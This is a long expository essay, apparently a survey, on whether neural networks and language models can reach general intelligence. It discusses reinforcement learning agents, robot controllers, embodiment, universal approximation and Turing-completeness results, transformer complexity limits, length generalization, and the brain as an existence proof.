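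Patel and Sutton disagree most about how people learn. Sutton said that infants wave their arms and move their eyes without examples to copy, and that squirrels learn all about the world without school. Patel countered that Arctic seal hunting involves too many steps for anyone to reason out, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called such copying a small addition to trial and error. He said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of general intelligence requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, and a squirrel falls far short of that.

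Sutton also criticises today's networks in general. He told Patel that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems a network has seen, but that nothing in it favours a solution that will also work on new ones. That criticism would apply to a robot controller as much as to a chatbot. When he launched a new laboratory in 2026, he called current deep learning "weak and inefficient", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. But he expects to fix it, and he plans to use neural networks in his own work.

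### What Sutton's and Silver's companies have shown

Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. In September it hired six senior people, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a system that beat top players of the video game StarCraft II. As of December 2026, the company does not seem to have published any research results.

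Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes their hope of building an agent that runs on 20 watts of power. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines the design, an agent that invents its own abstractions and keeps learning in all its parts. To keep new lessons from erasing old ones, the system learns a separate step size for each weight, so most weights barely change when a new example arrives. A second algorithm keeps adding units with random weights so that the network can continue to form new features.

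In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, Sutton said that he and Javed hope to achieve continual deep learning "in the next couple years". The blogger galtay's notes on an earlier talk include Sutton's progress chart, in which some parts of the design would be finished if continual deep learning worked, and others have "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". Javed thinks the same algorithms would work for a language model if developers trained it with them from the beginning. So the founders of Oak Lab think that language models could learn continually, but that developers train them the wrong way.

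Other researchers have made progress on part of the problem. Most reinforcement learning methods store past experience and train on it repeatedly. In 2024 Mohamed Elsayed and colleagues found a stable way to learn from each observation once and then discard it. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) extends this approach to tasks in which the agent sees only part of its situation and has to remember what it saw earlier.

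### Many tasks, one network

Programs have long learned to play games from experience. Silver and Sutton credit temporal-difference learning with superhuman play in backgammon, which Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon achieved in the 1990s. In 2017 AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, aided by a search through possible moves. Its 2019 successor, MuZero, was not given the rules. It learned a model that predicted rewards, values and good moves, and used that model to plan. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. But DeepMind trained a new network for each game, so the network that had mastered Go could not play chess.

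Patel asked Sutton whether this was a limit of the method. Sutton said that DeepMind had simply not been trying to build one agent for all the games, but he added that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere", by which he meant that no method reliably makes learning in one situation help in another. (On the Sequoia podcast he also said that nobody in the field has a system that learns a model and then plans with it. MuZero does this. Javed narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the system discovers for itself.)

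DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues released in 2023, learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions and then practises in the situations it predicts. It learned more than 150 tasks with the same training settings, though again with a separate network for each task. It was also the first system to find diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples.

DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, was a single transformer with 1.2 billion weights that played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. On more than 450 of 604 control tasks, it reached at least half of an expert's score. Gato learned by imitating recordings, mostly of other networks that had each learned one task, rather than by trial and error.

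To test whether learning some tasks helped with others, the Gato researchers held back four tasks and then trained the network on a few examples of each. Earlier training on everything else helped it swing up a pole and assemble parts with a simulated arm. It did not help with Atari boxing, which the researchers attributed to how different the game looks from the rest of the data.

| System | Tasks | One network for all of them? | Learned from |
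|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess, shogi, Go | No | Playing itself |
| MuZero (2019) | The same and 57 Atari games | No | Its own play |
| Gato (2022) | 604 control tasks, plus chat and captions | Yes | Recordings of experts, text, images |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | More than 150 | No | Its own play |
| AdA (2023) | Billions of generated tasks in one simulated world | Yes | Its own play |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | Minecraft | One game only | Recordings of people, then imagined play |
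| SIMA 2 (2025) | Many 3D video games | Yes | A language model, recordings of people, its own play |

Except for AdA, networks that learned only from their own play mastered one task at a time, and networks with many skills drew on recordings. DeepMind trained AdA by trial and error on small puzzles that a program kept generating. AdA could then work out what to do in a puzzle it had never seen within a few attempts, about as quickly as people did, without any change to its weights. This is good evidence that experience alone can produce a network that adapts. But all the puzzles took place in one simple simulated world with the same physics, and the engineers had to build that world first.

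Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents never moved from closed simulations with clear rewards to open-ended reality, and they write that human data supplied the breadth those agents lacked. They predict that future agents will combine that breadth with learning by acting.

In 2025, Dreamer 4 learned to predict Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then improved by practising in its own predictions, without playing the real game. Finding a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 found one in 0.7 percent of hour-long games and made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent. Networks that only imitated the recordings found no diamonds, so practice added something that imitation had not, although Dreamer 4 still rarely found one.

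SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent built on a version of Gemini, plays 3D games from the picture on the screen and follows spoken or written instructions. After learning from human players, it can practise in a new game while another copy of Gemini sets it tasks and scores its attempts. It roughly doubled the success rate of the first SIMA and could follow instructions in games it had never played. Sutton would presumably call Gemini's scores another prejudgement. Even so, an LLM that tries to chop down a tree and learns from failing is hard to describe as a mere imitator of text.

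### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Robots are a more demanding test because researchers cannot reset a physical setting, such as a kitchen, a million times. The leading robot controllers are vision-language-action models, networks that take in camera images and an instruction and output movements. Most of them start from a model already trained on text and images.

In April 2025 Physical Intelligence tested its robot controller π0.5 in three homes that were not in its training data. It put dishes in sinks, cleared up clothes and made beds in sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. The company had recorded about 400 hours of such work in roughly 100 other homes. With data from that many homes, the controller did nearly as well as one that had trained in the test environment. During the main stage of training, 97.6 percent of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, such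 as fixed robot arms and captioned pictures from the web. Without the web data, the robot was worse at finding kinds of objects it had not handled before.

π0.5 learned by imitation. Its successor π*0.6, from November 2025, also learned from its own attempts. A value function estimated how many steps remained before the task was done. Actions that shortened the estimate more than expected counted as good ones, and further training made them more likely. On the hardest tasks this more than doubled the number that the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failures. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. These are tasks in which the reward comes from the result, as Sutton wants, although people still stepped in to correct mistakes during training.

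In April 2026 the company reported that π0.7 could cook a sweet potato in an air fryer with spoken guidance at each step, although only two episodes in its training data involved an air fryer. Without guidance, it made a passable attempt. Its success rate rose from about 5 percent in early trials to 95 percent after someone spent half an hour rewording the instructions. That flexibility is impressive, but some of the intelligence came from the person who chose the words. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, could apply skills it had seen only on a two-armed tabletop robot to a humanoid. The developers ran all of these tests themselves.

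These robots are hard to classify as either LLMs or other networks. π0.5 consists of a model trained on images and text, plus a smaller network that turns that model's internal activity into motion. If an LLM is still an LLM after any further training, then a large part of π0.5 is an LLM. Anyone who says that LLMs cannot lead to general intelligence has to decide whether a generally intelligent descendant of π0.5 would refute the claim. LeCun could say that its abilities came from the robot data. The test without web data suggests that language training helps the robot recognize a colander, and that the robot learns from robot data how to pick one up.

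Language is not necessary for skilled movement, however. RoboJEPA, which learned without text, did better than π0.5 at grasping. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich trained a small network by reinforcement learning, mostly in simulation, to race a drone. It won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, but it could fly only that course. So far, the robots that can do the widest range of tasks use networks that learned from language.

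### Whether intelligence needs a body

Some researchers go further and hold that a system without a body cannot be intelligent. Rodney Brooks argued around 1990 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine should sense and act in it rather than reason about descriptions of it. Supporters of this view often cite a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements pulled the other round in a basket, so that both saw much the same things. The walking kitten learned to judge depth and to put out its paws before touching a surface. The carried kitten did not, but it caught up after two days of moving freely in the light.

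The experiment shows that kittens must move to learn to guide their movements by sight. It is much weaker evidence about reasoning. Children with severe forms of spinal muscular atrophy, who can barely move from infancy, generally have normal intelligence. They are not passive observers, because they can move their eyes and influence the people around them, but they cannot perform most other physical actions.

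A better argument for learning by acting is that a learner that can intervene can tell causes from coincidences when observation alone cannot. A falling barometer comes before a storm, so someone who only watches might conclude that barometers cause storms. Pushing the needle down by hand would show that they don't. The AAAI panel concluded that embodiment is sufficient for learning causal models but not strictly necessary, and there are two good reasons to agree that it isn't necessary. An agent can intervene without a body, as a coding agent does when it changes one line and runs the program again. A network can also learn how to experiment from other people's experiments. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network only to imitate an expert who tested which variables affected which. In a new situation, the network ran its own tests and used causal links that had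 never appeared in its training.

Sutton's argument requires only that a machine's actions have consequences it can learn from, so the machine does not have to be a robot. He told Sequoia Capital that it could operate entirely on the internet, for example by learning to route data better.

LeCun often points out that no robot matches a cat. A cat can judge a jump to a shelf it has never seen and land between the ornaments, and it learns to do this in months without any remote-control demonstrations. He is right about the gap, and the air fryer example does not close it. But robots can make espresso and fold shirts, which cats cannot, so the comparison depends on which skills one picks. The gap is also evidence about what engineers have built so far. It would count against neural networks in general only if there were a reason why better data, hands or training could not close it, and LeCun,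 who is building networks for robots himself, does not think there is one.

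## What a neural network can compute

A single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or, and general intelligence might similarly be beyond every neural network. Defenders of networks reply that intelligent behaviour is a function from what a system perceives to what it does, and that a large enough network can represent any function. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reject this reply in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They believe that no program can have general intelligence, but even they concede that the main obstacle is not a limit on which functions networks can represent.

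### The universal approximation theorem

The reply relies on a theorem that George Cybenko proved in 1989 for units with an S-shaped output function. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved a more general version the same year, and in 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues found the exact condition on the output function. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, give the theorem in this final form. Let σ, the function that each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum, be continuous. If σ is not a polynomial, then for every continuous function f of d inputs between 0 and 1, and every ε > 0, there are a number N and weights αᵢ, wᵢ and bᵢ such that

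|f(x) − Σ αᵢ σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)| < ε

for every x, where the sum runs from i = 1 to N. If σ is a polynomial, this fails for some f and ε.

Here x is the list of d inputs, and the sum is the output of a network with one hidden layer of N units. Unit i has input weights wᵢ and constant bᵢ, and αᵢ is the weight of its result in the sum. A continuous function is one without jumps. The tolerance ε is the largest error allowed, and a smaller ε may require a larger N. The inputs range from 0 to 1 for convenience, but the result holds for any closed and bounded region.

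Polynomials fail because adding units does not raise the degree of the output. If σ(z) = z², each unit outputs a quadratic function of the inputs, and a sum of quadratics is still a quadratic, so the network cannot follow a curve with two humps however many units it has.

### Building a curve out of bumps

A unit that applies the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to a single input x is almost a switch when its weight is large. For example, σ(1000(x − 0.4)) is very close to 0 when x is below 0.39 and very close to 1 when x is above 0.41. Subtracting a second unit, σ(1000(x − 0.5)), switches the output off again at 0.5, which leaves a bump of height 1 between 0.4 and 0.5.

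Ten such bumps side by side can approximate the curve x² between 0 and 1. Each bump's height is halfway between the lowest and highest values of x² on its interval, and the last bump extends slightly past 1. The largest error is about 0.095, near x = 1, where the curve rises from 0.81 to 1 while the bump stays at 0.905. With a hundred narrower and steeper bumps, the largest error is about 0.01. Ten bumps take 20 units, or 11 if neighbouring bumps share the unit at their common edge.

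With two inputs, a pair of units that responds only to the first input produces a wall across the square instead of a bump. A second pair produces a wall in the other direction. The two pairs' outputs add up to 2 where the walls cross and at most 1 elsewhere, so a fifth unit with a threshold of 1.5 responds only where they cross. A ten-by-ten grid of these five-unit blocks takes 500 units. With d inputs, each block takes 2d + 1 units and the grid has 10^d blocks, so three inputs take 7,000 units and ten take 210 billion. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and no computer could hold 10^784 blocks.

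(This construction uses a second hidden layer, which the theorem does not require. But a single layer of ordinary units also needs enormous numbers for some functions.)

Networks can recognise pictures with only millions of weights because the functions people care about have structure. For instance, a network can tell whether a count is odd with far fewer hidden units by counting than by storing every pattern. Extra layers can also reduce the size a network needs. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar cite a 2016 result by Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir, who found a function that a modest network with two hidden layers can compute but that a network with one can approximate only if its size grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

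### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. Finding them can be very hard even for a small network. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, if their degree can be as high as necessary, and this is not considered evidence that polynomials will become intelligent.

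The theorem also covers only the bounded region. At x = 2, every unit in the ten-bump network is switched on, the pairs cancel, and the network outputs 0 instead of 4. A different network could output 4 there, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer it, since both are equally accurate between 0 and 1.

Landgrebe and Smith add that the theorem applies only to a fixed function. People can answer the same question differently on Monday and on Friday because they remember what happened in between. But if the input is the system's whole history, a fixed rule can produce changing behaviour, just as gradient descent is a fixed rule that changes what a network does. Landgrebe and Smith would still object that no stable rule of this kind describes people in an open environment, but that is a claim about people and their surroundings, not about what networks can represent. Using the whole history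 as input does make the theorem harder to apply, because a history keeps growing and the theorem fixes the number of inputs in advance.

### Recurrent networks and Turing machines

A recurrent network feeds some of its outputs back in at the next step, so it can take inputs of any length and keep working for as long as necessary. In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape, on which it reads and rewrites one symbol at a time. They also proved that 886 units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape.

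Their trick is to store the tape in the digits of a number. Cutting the tape at the reading head gives two stacks, which are piles of symbols with only the top one accessible. The network represents a stack of 0s and 1s as a number q in base 4, with the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1. The stack 1, 0, 1 becomes

q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375

A unit finds the top symbol, here 1, by computing 4q − 2 and limiting the result to the range from 0 to 1. To remove that symbol, the network computes 4q − 3 = 0.4375, which represents the remaining stack 0, 1. To add a symbol, it divides q by 4 and adds 1/4 for a 0 or 3/4 for a 1. These are all weighted sums, so ordinary units can carry them out.

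The proof assumes unlimited precision. Each symbol takes two binary digits, so a standard 64-bit number has room for about 26 symbols, and a tape of a million symbols would need two million binary digits in the output of one unit. Each removal of a symbol also multiplies any error by four, so an error of one millionth grows to about 1 after ten removals. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) calls results of this kind impractical because they need arbitrary precision and an unlimited number of steps.

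Real computers don't have unlimited tapes either, but people still regard them as general-purpose machines. However, Siegelmann and Sontag's network needs more precise arithmetic for every symbol it stores, whereas a laptop can store more by adding memory, with no change in precision.

### Transformers of fixed depth

A transformer passes its input through the same number of layers whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that this limits what a transformer can do if it must answer immediately. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have a precision proportional to log n for an input of n tokens, which is enough to record a position but not the whole input. Such a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that a fixed number of layers of threshold units can solve when the number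 of units grows no faster than some power of n. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the limit to precision far higher than is used in practice.

TC⁰ includes addition, sorting and deciding whether a count is odd. It probably excludes many tasks in which each step depends on the one before, such as working out where five different cups end up after a long series of swaps, finding whether a route through one-way streets leads from A to B, and solving a system of linear equations. Most complexity theorists expect these tasks to lie outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

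The result also applies only to sufficiently long inputs, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when the input is short. They speculate that any design as parallel as the transformer has similar limits. Parallel processing makes it practical to train on enormous amounts of data. If they are right, the limit would apply to many networks unrelated to language.

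### Writing out intermediate steps

The limit on transformers changes if the model can write intermediate tokens and read them back, a method called chain of thought. With the five cups, the model can write down the arrangement after each swap. Each new arrangement depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so a few layers are enough for each step.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much this helps depends on the number of steps. If the number grows only as log n, the model gains little and still cannot solve the problem of the one-way streets. With a number of steps proportional to n, it can track the cups or simulate any machine with a fixed, finite memory. With n² steps, it can solve the street problem. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, the model can solve exactly the problems that an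 ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of n.

In their proof, each token records one step of a Turing machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the tape, the transformer finds the latest token from a step when the machine was at the same position on the tape. A computation of a thousand steps therefore takes about a thousand tokens. The proof uses an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard architecture, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that so many passes through a large model would probably require too much computation in practice. Still, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that most modern LLMs use intermediate steps of this kind. The theorem about immediate answers therefore does not describe how these models work on hard problems.

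Real models can read back only a limited amount of text, but an external memory gets round this limit. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans connected an existing Google language model to a memory it could read and write, and simulated a universal Turing machine without changing any of the model's weights. A system can be Turing universal with very little intelligence, though. The machine he chose has 15 states and two symbols, so the model had to apply at most 30 rules, which Schuurmans spelled out in prompts.

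### Inputs longer than any in training

These proofs are about weights that somebody could choose, but Delétang and colleagues tested what training finds. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks with inputs of 1 to 40 symbols, then tested them on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols. A network that had learned the rule should work on the longer inputs, while one that had learned a shortcut for short inputs should fail.

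The tasks come from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks problems by the memory they require. Regular tasks need a fixed amount of memory, context-free tasks need a stack, and context-sensitive tasks need a tape as long as the input. The networks were a simple recurrent network, versions of it with a stack or a tape, a transformer, and an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores). The scores below are the average percentage of correct symbols on the longer inputs, for the best of at least ten training runs. Guessing scores 50 on every task shown except sorting, where it scores 20.

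| Task | Recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | With stack | With tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the count odd? (regular) | 100 | 100 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string (context-free) | 62 | 61 | 62 | 100 | 100 |
| Duplicate a string (context-sensitive) | 50 | 58 | 53 | 53 | 100 |
| Add binary numbers (context-sensitive) | 50 | 56 | 54 | 53 | 100 |
| Multiply binary numbers (context-sensitive) | 50 | 53 | 52 | 53 | 59 |
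| Sort symbols (context-sensitive) | 28 | 99 | 92 | 78 | 71 |

The type of memory mattered most, and more training data did not make up for the wrong type. Inspection of a network with a stack showed that it reversed strings as a programmer would, by putting each symbol on the stack and then taking them off. The transformer did not fit the hierarchy well. It failed at a regular task but could sort, perhaps because sorting requires only counting the symbols, not tracking their order.

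Delétang and colleagues suspect that the transformer failed because it labels each symbol with its position, and its training did not include positions above 40. Its internal activity at length 50 resembled its activity in training, but at length 150 it was completely different. They also caution that a failure might be due to their training method. In the main experiments, the networks could not read back their own output, so those results do not apply to a model that writes out its steps.

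Newer designs do much better on regular tasks. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) describes a network that combines neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. Its depth grows slowly with the length of the input, from six rounds for 40 symbols to nine for 500. After training on up to 40 symbols, it scored 100 percent on 18 of 21 regular tasks and at least 96 percent on the others. Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent network designed for parallel training, scored 53 percent on deciding whether a count is odd, which fits Merrill and Sabharwal's speculation. But on ListOps, a test with nested operations on lists of numbers, every network that Pert and colleagues tried got worse on sequences longer than those in training.

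He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, offer a more general explanation of these failures. A network that stores the 41st symbol under the label "41" has learned nothing about that label from shorter strings. They compare it with a learner that moves a counter up by one for each symbol it hears and down by one for each symbol it says. To reverse a string, this learner repeatedly looks up the symbol it heard when the counter last had its current value. It sees only the symbol that the memory returns, not the counter's value. It can therefore be in only eight different situations, all of which occur in strings of two symbols, so a string of 500 adds no new ones.

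He and Wu built a memory on this principle and trained a controller to use it. After training on strings of at most five symbols, and with a larger counter, the system reversed a string of a million symbols without error. With training on up to 40 symbols, it solved five of Delétang's tasks that no LSTM or transformer had solved, including duplication and addition. Delétang's network with a tape had already solved those two, so it is more striking that the system handled strings far longer than its training examples. The preprint shows that a network with the right memory can learn a rule that works at any length the memory allows. But He and Wu designed the memory by hand, so the preprint doesn't show whether a network could develop such a memory itself.

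Transformers have also improved on their 2022 scores. He and Wu cite work from 2026 in which transformers copied strings of up to 5,005 symbols. These transformers mark positions with repeating cycles of 5, 7, 11 and 13, and 5,005 is the product of the four cycle lengths.

### Which impossibility claims fail

If some computer program could have general intelligence, so could a neural network, because a recurrent network with enough precision, or a transformer with enough written steps and memory, could run that program one instruction at a time. Such networks can carry out long chains of exact steps, so they are not limited to recognising patterns. A critic who expects symbolic programs to succeed where networks fail has to argue that a network would be too large, too slow or too hard to train.

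Results about what neural networks can compute do not refute two kinds of claim about their limits. First, a transformer that must answer without intermediate steps probably cannot solve certain problems when the input is long enough, however it is trained. Second, some arguments, such as Landgrebe and Smith's, hold that no program can be intelligent, and these would apply to neural networks because networks are programs too.

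None of this is evidence that training will succeed. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer, with weights chosen by hand, that decides without error whether the number of 1s in its input is odd. The best transformer that Delétang and colleagues trained on the same task did barely better than chance on longer inputs.

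## The brain as proof that networks can be intelligent

Proofs about what networks can compute are abstract, and many defenders of neural networks prefer to point to an example, the human brain. Their argument is short:

1. The brain is a neural network.
2. The brain is generally intelligent.
3. Therefore a neural network can be generally intelligent.

Hinton has relied on this argument for most of his career. In 2019 he told an audience that humans "are neural nets" and that "anything we can do they can do", according to VentureBeat's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses how AI might inform our understanding of the brain*. After winning the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, he recalled that most AI researchers had once thought it hopeless for a network to learn everything, because they believed that knowledge had to be innate or take the form of symbolic rules. He cited the fact that "we've got a brain"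 as evidence against them, according to Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024).

The argument uses the term "neural network" in two senses. In the first line it means living cells that exchange electrical pulses and chemicals, but in the conclusion it has to mean a computer program made of weighted sums. If it means living cells throughout, the conclusion is true but shows only that brains can be intelligent, and if it means a program throughout, the first line is false.

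The short version is still useful for ruling out some arguments against artificial networks. If an argument would also show that the brain can't reason, it must contain a mistake. Someone might argue, for instance, that a mass of connected units with no written rules inside cannot reason. Nobody has found written rules in the brain either, so the argument fails unless its proponent can name something else that the brain has and artificial networks lack.

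A stronger version of the argument avoids the ambiguity. Its first premise is that the brain is intelligent because of certain features, such as how its neurons combine signals and how their connections change with experience. Its second premise is that an artificial network can reproduce each of these features or do the same job in another way. It follows that an artificial network can be generally intelligent.

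Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told graduates in Toronto in 2025 that the brain is a biological computer and asked, "why can't the digital computer, a digital brain, do the same things?", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, offers the brain "as an existence proof" of a fairly simple core of intelligence that nobody has discovered yet. He writes in *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI* that researchers will probably learn to run "brain-like algorithms on computer chips" sooner or later.

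The dispute is over the second premise. Penrose rejects it because he thinks neurons use physical processes that no computer can simulate, but there is little evidence for such processes. The known differences between brains and artificial networks are a better test of the premise.

### How much one neuron does

In 2014 Sutskever argued that a big enough network with ten layers could do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second, if artificial neurons are roughly as capable as biological ones. He reasoned that a neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so a signal can pass through about ten neurons in a row in that time.

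In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem found that a biological neuron is far more capable than an artificial one. They built a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, and sent it signals through more than a thousand synapses, the connections between neurons. They then trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, when the neuron would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers to predict this well. Most of this complexity came from one kind of receptor, called NMDA, which makes a branch of the neuron respond much more strongly when several nearby inputs arrive together. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer could predict the neuron's firing well.

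With this correction, Sutskever's ten neurons in a row become 50 to 80 layers. Networks can be that deep, since GPT-3 already had 96 layers in 2020. The number of weights is a bigger problem. The networks that imitated a single neuron had millions of weights, and the human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. Even at only a million weights per neuron, imitating the whole cortex would take 1.6 × 10¹⁶ weights, 16,000 times the trillion in Kimi K2, a Chinese language model from 2025.

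But the estimate depends on the model used to imitate the neuron. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated neuron with fewer than 10,000 weights by using an artificial neuron whose internal memory fades slowly, as a real neuron's does. At that size, the cortex would need about 160 trillion weights. That is close to the number of synapses in the brain, which Hinton put at about 100 trillion in a 2020 interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton*. Real neurons may do more than the simulated one, but intelligence probably doesn't require copying every pulse to the millisecond. Since an artificial network did imitate the simulated neuron, the complexity of neurons means a larger network is needed, but it doesn't rule out the conclusion that networks can be intelligent.

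### What evolution supplies

Hinton told the journalist Nicholas Thompson in 2019 that an intelligent device must either be programmed or learn, and that people "certainly weren't programmed". His argument leaves out evolution. That same year, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that most animal behaviour is not learned. Spiders hunt without being taught, and a foal can stand and walk within hours of birth. Much of the wiring behind such behaviour must come from the genes.

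The genes cannot list every connection, however. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, and each can be one of four, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, and it takes about 36 bits to pick out one neuron among 86 billion. Listing the neuron each synapse leads to would therefore take 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador concluded that the genome contains compact rules for wiring, and he suggested that AI researchers look for similar rules.

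Artificial networks can have innate structure too, such as the shared weights in convolutional networks. So the brain's innate wiring does not undermine the conclusion that networks can be intelligent, though engineers may find it hard to discover what evolution found over hundreds of millions of years. The small size of the genome is encouraging, because it limits how complicated the brain's starting structure can be.

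Sutskever doubts that innate structure explains the most important human advantage. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he granted that evolution probably equipped people well for sight and movement. He recalled that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, despite having spent most of his time at home and seen little variety. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and people still learn them well. He infers that people have a better general method of learning, not just better starting knowledge. This is plausible but not conclusive, since people may learn mathematics using older abilities, such as judging quantities and finding their way.

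### Learning rules, data and power

Backpropagation sends errors backwards through the same weights that carried the signals forwards. A synapse carries its main signal in only one direction, so it is unclear how a brain could do this. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that small networks can learn even when the errors return through fixed random weights, which removes one difficulty. VentureBeat reported that Hinton thinks the success of gradient descent in very large networks makes it more plausible that the brain also follows a gradient, but that researchers would still have to find out how the brain gets that gradient.

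If he is wrong and the brain learns in an entirely different way, a programmer who knew the brain's learning rule could still build it into an artificial network, so the conclusion about neural networks in general would still hold. The narrower conclusion that deep learning can reach general intelligence would not follow, because deep learning trains by gradient descent and the brain would have become intelligent by some other method.

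People also need much less data than today's models. Sutskever told Patel that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he counts human learning as "a proof that it can be done", though he said a possible obstacle is that neurons may do more computing than we think. Hinton came to nearly the opposite view in 2023. He pointed out that GPT-4 probably had about a hundredth as many connections as a brain yet knew far more than any one person, so backpropagation might be the better learning algorithm. The two views are compatible, since backpropagation may be better at storing many facts in few weights, and brains at learning a skill from few examples. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, so by his definition the brain's advantage is the relevant one.

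If artificial networks need far more time or computation than the brain to learn the same things, that difference can become a barrier in practice. An undated Times Higher Education article cited Hinton's view that the brain proves a system can work out from data what is happening in the world. But it also reported that the algorithms of the time would need millions of years to learn what a child learns in its first year. Later algorithms and computers have greatly reduced that time.

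The difference in energy use is easier to calculate. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so by the age of 20 it has used about 3.5 megawatt-hours. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, nearly 370 times as much. This comparison leaves out the energy that evolution used, which can't be attributed to a single brain. Neither Legg and Hutter's definition nor that of Hendrycks and colleagues limits how much power a system can use. Power matters more under an economic definition, because a system that costs more to run than it earns would replace few workers.

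### Networks that send pulses

The brain saves energy partly because most of its neurons are silent at any moment. Overmann writes that 99 percent or more of the neurons in a population send no signal at a given time. Units in an ordinary artificial network pass on a number at every step, but units in a spiking neural network send a pulse only when enough input has built up. A simple spiking unit keeps a running total v. At each step it multiplies v by, say, 0.9, so that old input fades, and adds the new input. When v exceeds 1, the unit sends a pulse and resets v to zero. With an input of 0.4 at every step, v goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.084, so the unit fires on the third step.

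Gradient descent has trouble with spiking units because a pulse either happens or doesn't, so a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged. Researchers commonly work around this by calculating the slope as if the output rose smoothly near the threshold, a method called a surrogate gradient. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) survey progress of this kind, including spiking transformers. They say the field's main unsolved problems include lifelong learning without forgetting and combining spikes with large pretrained models.

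In June 2026, Overmann argued for spiking networks on the grounds that evolution optimised brains for low energy use and continuous learning, both of which current AI lacks. Following the neuroscientist David Marr, he distinguishes what a system does, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. He wants to copy the brain's procedure rather than its individual cells, but admits that neuroscientists know very little about that procedure. He proposes a memory that stores sets of active units and retrieves a whole set from a part of it. The core takes about 50 lines of code, and he says that it can support small models of basic mental functions. He calls a minimal general intelligence "a realistic research goal", but small models are weak evidence for that.

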